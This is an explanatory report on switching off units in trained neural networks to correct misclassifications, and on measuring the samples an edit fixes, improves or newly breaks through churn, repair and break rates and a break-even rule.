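# Switching off units to correct a trained network, and how to count the errors fixed and the errors created

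## What it means to switch off a unit in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through layers of small computing elements called units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, using many labelled examples. The trained network still gets some inputs wrong, and engineers usually respond with more training or better data. They can instead leave the training alone and force a few chosen units to output zero whenever the network runs. Researchers often do this, under names such as ablation and knockout, to find out what the parts of a network contribute, and some do it to correct errors. Most of the evidence on such corrections comes from image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, but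 the same operation works in language models.

### From an input to a class

Mammadova (2025), in *Refining Neural Network Interpretability Through Activation Modification Techniques*, trained a small network to sort brain scans into four classes, three for kinds of tumour and one for no tumour. Each scan enters as 67,500 numbers, three colour values for each of 150 × 150 pixels. The network has six hidden layers, with 512 neurons in the first and 16 in the last, followed by an output layer with one neuron per class.

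A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes to the next layer. An activation of zero is therefore common. *NNrepair* (2021), a method for repairing classifiers, describes neurons as on or off for a given input, and Mammadova found that most neurons are inactive most of the time.

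Many image networks use convolutional filters. A filter applies one small set of weights at every position of the image, producing a grid of activations that are strong wherever the filter's pattern occurs. "Unit" commonly means a neuron or a filter. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) extends the term to any single number that a network computes from its input, including weighted combinations of neurons.

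The last step turns activations into a prediction. In their paper on *FIND*, a system for debugging text classifiers, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) write this step as p = softmax(Wf + b). Here f is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, and W holds one weight for each pair of class and unit. Multiplying W by f and adding the constants b gives a score z_c for each class c. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which are positive and sum to one. The network predicts the class with the highest score, which also has the highest probability. Softmax does not guarantee that a prediction with probability 0.9 is right nine times in ten.

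Accuracy on a test set is the share of samples whose predicted class matches the label. Mammadova's network reached 79.8%. Every error lowers accuracy by the same amount, whether the network ranked the true class a close second or last. In many of the errors the true class ranked second, so Mammadova tried to correct the predictions for those scans by altering activations.

### Overwriting one activation

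Switching off a unit means forcing its activation to zero, or to another fixed value, on every input. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe the simplest version in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They set the unit's output to zero, leave the rest of the network intact, and do not retrain it. In practice, a program runs the network on a sample up to the unit's layer, overwrites the unit's activation (the whole grid, if the unit is a filter), and runs the later layers as usual on the altered values. The earlier layers and the other units in the same layer keep their values.

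Setting a unit in the last hidden layer to zero subtracts from each class score the unit's activation times its weight to that class. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a known failure in which a network classifies an apple with the word "iPod" written on it as an iPod. A made-up network with three units, which respond to a round shape, a stalk and written letters, can reproduce this failure. On the apple photo, their activations are 2, 1 and 3. Their weights are 1, 1 and 0 to the class "apple"; 0.5, 0 and 1 to "iPod"; and 0.5, 1 and 0 to "pear". The table gives the outcome for four values of the letters unit.

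| Value of the letters unit | Apple score | iPod score | Pear score | Probability of apple | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no edit) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | iPod |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | apple |
| 0.5 (its average over many photos) | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.63 | apple |
| 2.5 (its value on another photo) | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.33 | iPod |

Changing the activation from 3 to zero lowers the iPod score by three points, so the network now predicts apple, even though the apple score is unchanged. On a photo without lettering, the activation is already zero, so the edit changes nothing. For a unit further from the output, simple subtraction doesn't give the new scores, because the change passes through more weights and ReLUs and can turn other units on or off.

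### Zero, the average, or another input's value

The three replacement values in the table change the activation in different ways. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, writes the activation on input x as a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the average over some reference data and δ(x) is the deviation on this input. Replacing the activation with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only δ(x). Using the value from another input x′ keeps μ but replaces δ(x) with δ(x′), so the later layers receive information about the wrong input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all three in language models and found that accuracy fell most with the value from another input, which the paper describes as actively misleading.

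Setting a unit to zero can also cause problems. Training fits the later layers to the values the unit normally produces, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama distinguish the harm of losing the information the unit carried from the harm of running the remaining computation on values outside its usual range. The second harm should be milder for a ReLU unit that often outputs zero anyway.

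The effect of the replacement value depends on the network. Pochinkov and colleagues overwrote a random half of the neurons in the attention layers (the layers that pass information between positions in the input) of several models. The language model Mistral 7B predicted the next piece of text correctly 60.1% of the time before the edit. Accuracy fell to 49.7% with averages, 48.0% with zeros, and between 17.9% and 27.0% with values from random text. In an image classifier, zeros and averages both reduced accuracy from 80.3% to 48.7%. Overwriting half the neurons is a much larger change than any repair, so these results are weak evidence about the size of the effect for one unit. The two edits to the image classifier may also have left different images correctly classified, even though their overall accuracy was the same.

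Setting a unit to zero is nearly the same as setting it to its average, μ, when μ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied both methods to language models, using one average pooled over all units, and correlated the resulting drops in accuracy. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five models with averages near zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages often lie well away from zero. Using the average is not always less disruptive. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studied networks that grade language models' answers, found more variable results with averages and used zeros.

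A repair must set the unit to a value that is available on every new input, which in practice means a constant. The constant need not be zero or the unit's overall average. In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite make a network respond as if a concept were absent by setting the relevant neurons to their median activation over samples without that concept.

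### Weights, retraining and removal for study

Some weight changes deactivate a unit. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) turn off a filter by zeroing its weights and the constants added after it, so that the next layer always receives zero. In *FIND*, a mask multiplies the unit's column of W by zero, with the same effect. Most other weight changes alter a unit's influence only partially or only for some classes, whereas deactivation removes it for every class. *NeuroInspect* (2023) adjusts last-layer weights instead of deactivating units, because every class uses all the units and excluding one can degrade the whole model.

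Retraining a network after switching off units is a separate step, even when it follows immediately. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) sets the largest weights to zero, holds them there and trains the rest, which measures how well a network can adapt to losing those weights. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports the results of the two steps separately. Its classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, and it relied heavily on gender. A person inspected 67 features and switched off the 55 that looked irrelevant to the profession, which raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. Further training raised it to 93.1%, and that additional 4.6-point gain should not be counted as an effect of switching off features.

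Researchers also switch off units to study a network rather than correct it. Bau and colleagues found that removing four of the 512 units in one layer reduced accuracy at recognising ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) likewise removes units to learn what each contributes to classification. Someone repairing a network looks for units whose removal improves its results, and also has to consider the effect on every other sample.

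### How people choose the units

One way to guess a unit's role is to look at the images that activate it most strongly. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) showed annotators six images for a unit, the three strongest from each of two classes, and asked whether they shared a pattern and whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. A unit that responds to the surroundings is a natural candidate for switching off. For text, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues drew word clouds of the phrases that activate each unit and had ten people judge each cloud. They switched off a unit if the majority did not pick the class its weights supported. On biographies of surgeons and nurses, this removed about 11 of 30 units.

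Mammadova drew heatmaps of whole layers, with brighter cells for more active neurons, and used them to set a threshold at 10% of the layer's highest activation. The edit then multiplied activations above the threshold by one factor and those below it by another, which could be as low as zero. This is only loosely a form of deactivation, because which neurons fall above or below the threshold changes from scan to scan.

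Researchers can also score each unit's part in a particular error. Levin and colleagues start from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on a sample. They compute how steeply the loss changes with each weight, ignore the sign, and average over the weights of a filter. They then subtract the filter's mean score over many samples and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. A high result means that the loss on this sample is unusually sensitive to that filter. The calculation requires the true label, so it is useful for diagnosing known errors.

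Switching off units has practical advantages over retraining. Overwriting activations needs no training run, and Mammadova notes that retraining may be impractical or not permitted in medicine or finance. Removing the override restores the original network exactly, provided nobody has fine-tuned it in the meantime. Switching off a unit might also correct a cause of errors. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues argue that feedback on single predictions addresses only those examples and can add up to a worse model, while a faulty component may cause errors that nobody has yet seen.

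The evidence often falls short of that hope. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists common problems: an intervention changes several behaviours at once, it works on one input but fails on a similar one, or several different features appear to explain the same behaviour equally well. Single neurons can also be hard to interpret. The professor-and-nurse experiment succeeded with features that a second network had extracted from the activations. When the researchers tried ordinary neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and abandoned that version.

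### Training, selection and test sets

A fair test of an edit needs samples for three purposes. The training set is used to fit the weights, and the selection set is used to choose which units to switch off and how many. The held-out test set is used for neither, so it can measure the edit's effect on new samples. The study of syntactic agreement, for instance, picked its units on 500 pairs of sentences and measured the effect on another 500. Some papers call the selection set a "validation set", while others use that name for the held-out set. Bau and colleagues used training samples as the selection set, but a network usually makes few errors on its training samples, which leaves few to diagnose.

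*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes an experiment in which the jobs overlap. The researchers trained an image classifier on ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images. It scored 58.8% on 1,000 test images with random names in the corner. The researchers then used an automatic captioning method to find 300 units that respond to text, and zeroed these one after another, starting with those that mattered least on validation images. Accuracy on the test images rose by 4.9 points with 13 units off, but choosing 13 required the test labels. When the researchers used validation images to choose the number instead, they switched off 8 units and accuracy rose by 3.1 points.

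Even on a proper test set, the change in accuracy shows only the net effect of an edit. On 1,000 images, a gain of 3.1 points means 31 more right answers, but the edit may have corrected 31 images and harmed none, or corrected 131 and spoiled 100 that had been right. Mammadova's search for the best factors ran only on misclassified training scans, so it could not detect right answers that became wrong. To know whether the edit helped, one has to compare results sample by sample and count both the errors fixed and the errors created.

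## Counting corrected, improved and newly broken samples

Counting the outcomes of an edit requires running the network twice on the same labelled samples, once without the edit and once with it. Each sample then stays right, stays wrong, changes from wrong to right (a corrected sample), or changes from right to wrong (a newly broken sample). The same counting method works for any change to a model, and much of the recent work on it concerns language models that researchers have compressed or asked to revise their answers.

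### The outcome table

Suppose a network gets 800 of 1,000 test samples right. Two edits, A and B, both raise this to 810, with the following outcomes.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A, right before | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Edit A, wrong before | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Edit B, right before | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Edit B, wrong before | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The samples that are right before an edit are those that stay right plus those it breaks. The samples that are right afterwards are those that stay right plus those it corrects. Subtracting one total from the other cancels the samples that stay right and leaves an identity:

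change in accuracy = (corrected − newly broken) / all samples

Edit A gains (10 − 0)/1,000 and edit B gains (60 − 50)/1,000, so each gains one percentage point. Churn adds the two counts instead of subtracting them:

churn = (corrected + newly broken) / all samples

It is 1% for edit A and 11% for edit B.

A net change of zero is just as ambiguous, because it can mean either that no answers were corrected or broken, or that equal numbers were. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had language models reconsider their answers to 1,319 arithmetic word problems. One model, OLMo-3-7B, got 533 right both times and had no corrected or newly broken answers, because the procedure kept its first answer to nearly every problem. In Singh (2026), *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, a compressed model corrected 34 of the original model's answers on a 198-question test and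 broke another 34, so about a third of the answers changed between right and wrong. That case is extreme, and equal counts are more likely to occur by chance on a small test. But of the 1,707 comparisons Singh collected between compressed models and their originals, 145 showed exactly equal accuracy, and in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the table is valid only if both runs use the same samples and the same rule for what counts as right. Singh found leaderboard entries that violated the first condition by comparing a model's score on one set of questions with its compressed version's score on another. In a separate check, changing only the program that extracts the final answer from a model's text raised the model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

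Predictions for some samples can also change without any edit. At the reduced numerical precision common in language models, two options can have exactly equal scores, and a trivial difference in the calculation then decides the prediction. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found such ties between the two leading options in a median of 1.16% of predictions. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressing a small decision model, checks for this kind of noise by rerunning the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and orderings and counting the answers that change. The equivalent check for a deactivation is to run the unedited network twice, since the edit can't have caused any churn between those runs.

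### What two accuracies leave open

Many papers report only the accuracy before and after a change. If a network goes from 800 to 810 right answers out of 1,000, the edit may have done anything from correcting 10 samples and breaking none to correcting 200 and breaking 190. Churn could therefore range from 1% to 39%.

The upper limit on disagreement is 39%, the sum of the two error rates (20% and 19%), because two models can disagree on a sample only if at least one of them is wrong. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) states this bound for any two models. *Launch and Iterate*, by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, introduced churn as a measure for comparing successive versions of a classifier, and gives its range as 1% to 19% when accuracy rises from 90% to 91%.

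Reitich applied the same reasoning to a published result in which GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 arithmetic problems and went from 191 right to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the revision could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of them, and it broke between 8 and 17 right answers. In another version of the experiment, the procedure left every right answer unchanged and the total rose from 191 to 195, so the revision must have corrected exactly four answers.

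Deactivation has no such safeguard, because it applies to every input, including those the network already gets right. Readers can't work out the counts of corrected, improved and newly broken samples from the accuracies, so whoever made the edit has to publish those counts.

### The break-even rule

The counts are easier to compare between networks as shares of the samples that could have changed in each direction:

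repair rate = corrected / wrong before

break rate = newly broken / right before

Edit A has a repair rate of 10/200, or 5%, and a break rate of zero. Edit B has a repair rate of 60/200, or 30%, and a break rate of 50/800, or 6.25%.

Let p be the accuracy before the edit, r the repair rate and b the break rate. The corrected samples are then a share (1 − p)r of the whole test set, and the newly broken ones are a share pb. The accuracy identity becomes:

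change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pb

For edit B this is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.01. Accuracy rises only if the first term is larger than the second, which means:

b < r(1 − p)/p

An edit that repairs 30% of the wrong samples can break up to 7.5% of the right ones without lowering overall accuracy if the network starts at 80% accuracy. The limit falls to 3.3% at 90% accuracy and to about 1.6% at 95%, because the number of right samples for every wrong one rises from four at 80% accuracy to nineteen at 95%. Reitich notes that at 95%, a break rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the edit corrects every error.

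If edit B had the same two rates on a network with 95% accuracy, it would correct 15 samples in 1,000 and break about 59. But the rates might not stay the same. Reitich treats them as measurements of one operation on one set of tasks, and the errors that remain in a very accurate network may well be harder to correct.

Published rates show how much the starting accuracy matters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, asked eleven language models the same arithmetic problems twice and measured how often a wrong answer became right and a right answer became wrong. The table compares two of the models and includes the break-even limit calculated from the rule above.

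| Model | Accuracy before | Repair rate | Break rate | Break-even limit | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 18.3% | +7.1 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.5 points |

GPT-4 Turbo changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than Llama did, but its accuracy still fell because it started with so many more right answers.

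The same rule applies to image classifiers. In *NEURECOVER*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) repaired classifiers by adjusting selected weights. One of their traffic-sign classifiers started at 96.2% accuracy, with 474 errors among 12,630 test images. The repair corrected 13.4% of the errors (roughly 64 images) but broke 1.7% of the right predictions (roughly 204), so accuracy fell by about one percentage point. To break even, the repair could have broken only about 0.5% of the right predictions. Switching off units in an accurate network carries the same risk, so anyone who does it should measure the break rate at least as carefully as the repair rate.

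### Samples that improve but stay wrong

An improved sample is wrong both before and after the edit, but the network gives its true class a higher probability afterwards. The apple with "iPod" written on it was an improved sample when the letters unit took the value 2.5. The probability of apple rose from 0.24 to 0.33, but the network still predicted iPod. The margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes, rose from −1 to −0.5.

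An edit can also leave a prediction correct but shrink its margin. Accuracy doesn't reflect this either, though the sample is now closer to becoming wrong. Zhang measured similar changes in one language model and found that reconsidering a question often lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer.

The definition of "improved" considers only the true class's probability. With more than two classes, that probability can rise just because a third class's score falls. The margin is a better measure because it compares the true class with its strongest rival. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is easy to compute. The table shows four possible results of an edit for another invented apple photo.

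| Case | Apple | iPod | Pear | Prediction | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | iPod | −0.81 |
| 1. Only the pear score falls | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.07 | iPod | −0.81 |
| 2. The rival gains more | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | iPod | −1.03 |
| 3. Another wrong answer wins | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | pear | −0.41 |
| 4. Apple loses a little | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.40 | iPod | −0.77 |

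Case 1 could come from switching off a unit in the last hidden layer that supports only pear. The scores for apple and iPod stay the same, and those two classes divide the probability that pear loses. Apple rises from 0.20 to 0.29, so the photo counts as improved, but it is no closer to a right prediction. In case 2, the photo also counts as improved, even though it is further from a right prediction than before.

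In case 3, the photo is closer to a right prediction by either measure, but the network has replaced one wrong prediction with another, which changes what users see but not the accuracy. Case 4 doesn't meet the definition because the probability of apple falls slightly, even though the photo is closer to a right prediction. These conflicts can't arise with only two classes, because the other class loses exactly as much probability as the true class gains.

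Even so, these smaller movements are informative. A selection set may contain only a few errors, of which an edit might correct two or three. If the margin also rises on most of the remaining errors, that is some evidence that the edit pushes in the right direction, and perhaps that a stronger version would correct more. Arachne, a method that searches for better weights, uses this kind of information (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019, *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*). Its search criterion combines the numbers of corrected and still-right samples with the network's loss on each group, and the loss terms reflect improvements and damage too small to change the counts.

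Cormier and colleagues also define a graded measure, smooth churn, for two-class classifiers. Each wrong prediction gets a penalty of 1. The penalty for a right prediction falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the network's confidence rises to a chosen threshold, and smooth churn is the average change in penalty between two models. It therefore registers right predictions that lose confidence near the threshold, but it misses improved samples, because every wrong prediction gets the same penalty however close it is to being right.

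Improved samples should not be added to the corrections. The network still gets all of them wrong, so they add nothing to accuracy, and including them would break the identity. Many of them also appear even when an edit does not move outputs toward the right answer overall. Felicio examined predictions in which the top two options were close and found that compression narrowed the gap between them about as often as it widened it. If edit B had a similarly undirected effect on the 140 samples that stay wrong, about 70 of them would count as improved. Adding these to the 60 corrections would give 130 samples "corrected or improved" against 50 broken, which looks much better than 60 against 50.

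An edit can improve many samples without correcting any. Suppose it halves every class score. The order of the classes stays the same, so no prediction changes, but the probabilities move closer together. On the original apple photo, the probability of apple would rise from 0.24 to 0.31, and the margin would rise from −1 to −0.5. Checking margins on the wrong samples would therefore not reveal the problem, but checking them on the right samples would, because those margins would also halve. Switching off many units might have a similar effect, since it leaves fewer activations to build up the scores. A report on improved samples should therefore also give the number of wrong samples that got worse and the number of right samples that lost margin.

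### The same counts under other names

Researchers in several fields have developed these measures separately. The table lists each measure's formula, its values for the two edits, and its other names.

| Measure | Formula | Edit A | Edit B | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | (corrected + newly broken) / all samples | 1% | 11% | flips, accuracy-state churn |
| Positive flip rate | corrected / all samples | 1% | 6% | |
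| Negative flip rate | newly broken / all samples | 0% | 5% | |
| Repair rate | corrected / wrong before | 5% | 30% | correction rate, recovery rate, Critique Score, Gain |
| Break rate | newly broken / right before | 0% | 6.25% | corruption rate, harm rate, Harm |

"Repair rate" and "break rate" come from work on repairing image classifiers, including that of Sohn and Tokui and their colleagues. "Positive flip" and "negative flip" come from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which studies what happens when a new classifier replaces an old one. For language models, Reitich uses the terms "correction" and "corruption", and Zhang uses "recovery" and "harm". Yang and colleagues call the repair rate the Critique Score, and their Confidence Level is the share of right answers that stay right, or one minus the break rate. *Error Correction in Multiclass Image Classification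 of Facial Emotion on Unbalanced Samples* (Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko, 2025) measures Gain and Harm separately for each emotion.

"Flip" and "churn" each have two meanings. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, count a flip when an answer changes between right and wrong. Felicio counts any change in the top option, including a change from one wrong option to another. The table uses "churn" for changes between right and wrong, but Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, define it as the share of samples whose prediction differs. The two meanings agree when there are two classes, but can give different counts when there are more. If 30 of the 140 samples that stay wrong under edit B switch from one wrong class to another, 14% of predictions change, while churn as the table defines it remains 11%.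 Counting changed predictions needs no labels, but it can't separate corrections from breaks.

Other papers also define "improved" and "margin" differently. Tokui and colleagues use "improved data" for samples that change from wrong to right, which this report calls corrected samples. Felicio and *Sirius-Tiamat* measure the margin from the original model's top choice instead of the true class. This gives a confidently wrong prediction a large positive margin, while the definition used here gives it a large negative one.

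### How the denominator can flatter an edit

The claim that edit B "repairs 30% of errors and breaks only 5% of samples" would be true, but the 30% is a share of the 200 errors and the 5% is a share of all 1,000 samples. As shares of all samples, the edit corrects 6% and breaks 5%. Of the 110 samples that change between right and wrong, 60 (about 55%) become right.

With a more accurate network, the same style of report can make a loss look like a gain. Suppose 950 of 1,000 samples are right, and an edit corrects 15 and breaks 20. The edit repairs 30% of errors and breaks only 2% of samples, but accuracy falls by half a percentage point. Calculating the break rate properly, as a share of the right samples, only raises it to 2.1%. Tokui and colleagues warn that a 1% break rate usually outweighs a 1% repair rate, because right samples generally far outnumber wrong ones. Readers therefore need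 either the starting accuracy or the raw counts to tell whether the edit helped overall.

The negative flip rate equals the break rate multiplied by the starting accuracy, so the two rates differ greatly for a weak model. In one of Zhang's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B at first answered only 230 of the 1,319 arithmetic problems correctly. Reconsidering them corrected 381 answers and broke 44. Those 44 are 3.3% of all the answers (the negative flip rate) but 19.1% of the answers that had been right (the break rate). The negative flip rate is low mostly because there were few right answers to lose.

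Yan and colleagues also define a relative negative flip rate, which helps to compare datasets with different error rates. They divide the negative flip rate by the old accuracy times the new error rate, which is the share of samples expected to break if the two models made their errors independently. For edit B, this is 0.05/(0.80 × 0.19), or about 33%. An edit that also breaks 50 samples but corrects none has a new error rate of 25%, so its relative rate is 0.05/(0.80 × 0.25), or 25%. This edit is clearly worse than B, but its relative rate is lower, and so better, because its higher error rate makes the denominator larger.

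The denominator may also cover only part of the test set. Sohn and colleagues calculate the repair rate over the one to five inputs they are trying to fix, and the break rate over 200 inputs chosen for the search that the network already gets right. A break rate of zero on those 200 doesn't rule out new errors among thousands of others, so they also report accuracy on the full training and test sets.

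Averaging over classes gives some samples more weight than others. Lebedev and colleagues use a simple average of Harm that weights every emotion equally, although their test images include 1,506 happy faces and only 88 fearful ones. If the classifier starts out equally accurate on both emotions, breaking one fearful face therefore raises the average about 17 times as much as breaking one happy face. Equal weighting may be sensible when rare classes matter, but the average no longer fits the accuracy identity. If a paper reports the four counts in the outcome table, separately for each class when classes differ much in size, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

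## Why switching off one unit corrects some samples and breaks others

A unit in the last hidden layer has the same weights to the classes on every input. If it pushes some photos of apples toward the wrong answer "iPod", it also pushes photos of iPods toward the right one, and switching it off removes both effects. A short calculation gives the exact effect on each sample for these units, but only an approximate one for units further from the output.

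### What one unit adds to the margin

The score of class c is, as before, a weighted sum of activations plus a constant: z_c = Σ_k w_ck h_k + b_c, with h_k for the activation of unit k and w_ck for its weight to class c. On a sample of true class y, the lead of y over a rival class j is therefore:

z_y − z_j = Σ_k (w_yk − w_jk) h_k + (b_y − b_j)

Setting the activation of unit k to zero deletes one term of this sum, so the lead changes by:

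−(w_yk − w_jk) h_k

If the edit sets the activation to some other constant a, then h_k − a takes the place of h_k.

The margin is the smallest of the leads over the rival classes. To correct a wrong sample, the edit must put the true class ahead of every rival. For the class j that the network wrongly predicted, this means:

(w_jk − w_yk) h_k > z_j − z_y

The unit's push toward the wrong class has to be larger than the gap between the two scores. In addition, no third class may come out on top. A right sample breaks if, for at least one rival j:

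(w_yk − w_jk) h_k > z_y − z_j

Switching off a unit breaks a correctly classified sample when the unit's support for the true class is larger than that class's lead. Correcting a misclassified sample requires the true class to outscore every other class, whereas a break requires only one other class to outscore the true class.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses the same product of weight and activation in language models for a unit's direct effect on the score of each possible next word, before the model's final rescaling step.

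### One unit, five photos

The made-up network that classified a labelled apple as an iPod had units for round shapes, stalks and letters. Suppose it also has a unit for lit screens, with a weight of 1 to "iPod" and 0 to the other classes. The letters unit also has weights of 1 to "iPod" and 0 to "apple", so switching it off adds its activation to an apple's lead over "iPod" and subtracts its activation from an iPod's lead over "apple".

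| Photo | Round, stalk, letters, screen | Lead before | Change | Lead after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple labelled "iPod" | 2, 1, 3, 0 | −1 | +3 | +2 | corrected |
| Plain apple | 2, 1, 0, 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 | stays right |
| Apple beside a lit phone | 2, 1, 1, 3 | −2 | +1 | −1 | improved, stays wrong |
| iPod, screen on | 2, 0, 3, 3 | +5 | −3 | +2 | stays right |
| iPod from the back | 2, 0, 3, 0 | +2 | −3 | −1 | newly broken |

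The labelled apple and the back of the iPod both have a letters activation of 3, and the edit moves them by the same amount in opposite directions. (After the edit, the labelled apple's strongest rival is "pear", so its margin is +1, although it leads "iPod" by 2.)

Whether this edit raises accuracy depends on the mix of photos. With 40 apples with written labels and 10 iPods seen from the back, it corrects 40 samples and breaks 10, and reversing the mix reverses the result. The second mix is probably closer to the training data, since training would probably not have given letters a positive weight to "iPod" if they usually appeared on fruit. There are signs of the same effect in real classifiers. Levin and colleagues found the same filters implicated in mistaking one class for another and in the reverse mistake.

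### Which samples change first

A sample changes between right and wrong only if the push is larger than its margin. The labelled apple needs a push of more than 1 point to become right, and the iPod from the back needs more than 2 points to become wrong. If the letters unit's activation on both photos falls gradually from 3, the apple becomes right when the activation drops below 2, and the iPod becomes wrong when it drops below 1. When several units in the last hidden layer are switched off, their pushes add up, and the total is compared with the margin in the same way.

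Almost any edit will therefore change the network's predictions on nearly tied samples, even if the edit has nothing to do with the cause of the errors. Some of those predictions were wrong and others were right, so the edit corrects a few samples and breaks a few others. An accurate network gets most samples right, so even if only a small share of those are nearly tied, they can outnumber the errors that the edit could correct.

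Switching off a unit can correct samples without breaking any if the unit is active only on the errors, since the edit changes nothing where h_k is zero. The same is possible if the correctly classified samples that rely on the unit have margin to spare, like the iPod with its screen on. A gentler edit sometimes uses this margin. Setting the letters unit to 1.5 instead of zero corrects the labelled apple (3 points against 2.5) and keeps the iPod seen from the back correct (2.5 points against 2). But this edit sets the unit to 1.5 on every photo, including those without letters. A plain apple photographed from below, with no stalk in view, has 2 points for "apple" and 1 for "iPod". Setting the unit to 1.5 raises "iPod" to 2.5 points and breaks this sample, which switching the unit off would have left unchanged.

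### What happens to individual classes

Switching off a unit in an earlier layer changes the lead by roughly −g_k h_k, where g_k is the slope of the lead with respect to the unit's activation. In the last hidden layer this slope is constant and equals the weight difference, but in earlier layers it varies as later ReLUs switch on or off. Suppose a later unit outputs ReLU(2 − h_k). At h_k = 3 it outputs 0, and a slight change in h_k has no effect through it. Setting h_k to 0 raises its output to 2, a change that the approximation misses because it uses the slope at 3. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a study of misleading interventions, cites a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that such interaction effects grow with the distance between the original and the replacement activation. The approximation is therefore likely to be least reliable for strongly active units, whose removal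 also tends to matter most.

Experiments on such units still show large effects on particular classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou and colleagues (2018) switched off single filters in AlexNet, an early image network they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They tested it on 200 held-out images per class. Removing a filter that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. These two classes had net losses of 46 and 30 correct answers, together roughly half of the net loss over all 73,000 images. Removing another filter, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

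For more than half the filters in that layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of this is selection, because the worst of 365 classes will look bad partly by chance. But Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a combination of filters, one at a time, and the worst-hit class lost less accuracy. Removing the five filters that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by 28 points on average, while removing random filters made almost no difference.

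Accuracy rose slightly for a few classes when a filter was off. From the margin formula, we would expect gains among scenes that the network had mistaken for bedrooms, but Zhou and colleagues saw no meaningful connection between the classes that gained and what the filters detect. These small, scattered gains could come from changed predictions on samples whose top scores were nearly tied.

Bau and colleagues switched off more units at once, in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a larger network for the same 365 scene classes. They ranked the layer's 512 units by their effect on recognising ski resorts. Switching off the top 20 reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes in held-out images from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The small drop in accuracy over all classes, from 53.3% to 52.6%, is a net loss of about 256 of the 36,500 validation images. Only 100 of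 those images show ski resorts, so more than half of the loss must have come from other classes.

The reverse experiment kept those 20 units and switched off the other 492. The network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes 77.7% of the time, but its accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. Bau and colleagues repeated both tests for every class. Removing a class's top 20 units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. For ski resorts, removing some of the least important units even improved accuracy, as one would expect if those units mostly support rival classes. An edit tuned on one class can therefore work well for that class while severely reducing accuracy on the others, and losses in a particular class may justify rejecting an edit that raises overall accuracy.

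### Do easily interpreted units matter more?

The bed filter has an obvious subject, and it is tempting to assume that such units do most of the work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, challenged this. They scored each unit's preference for one class with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

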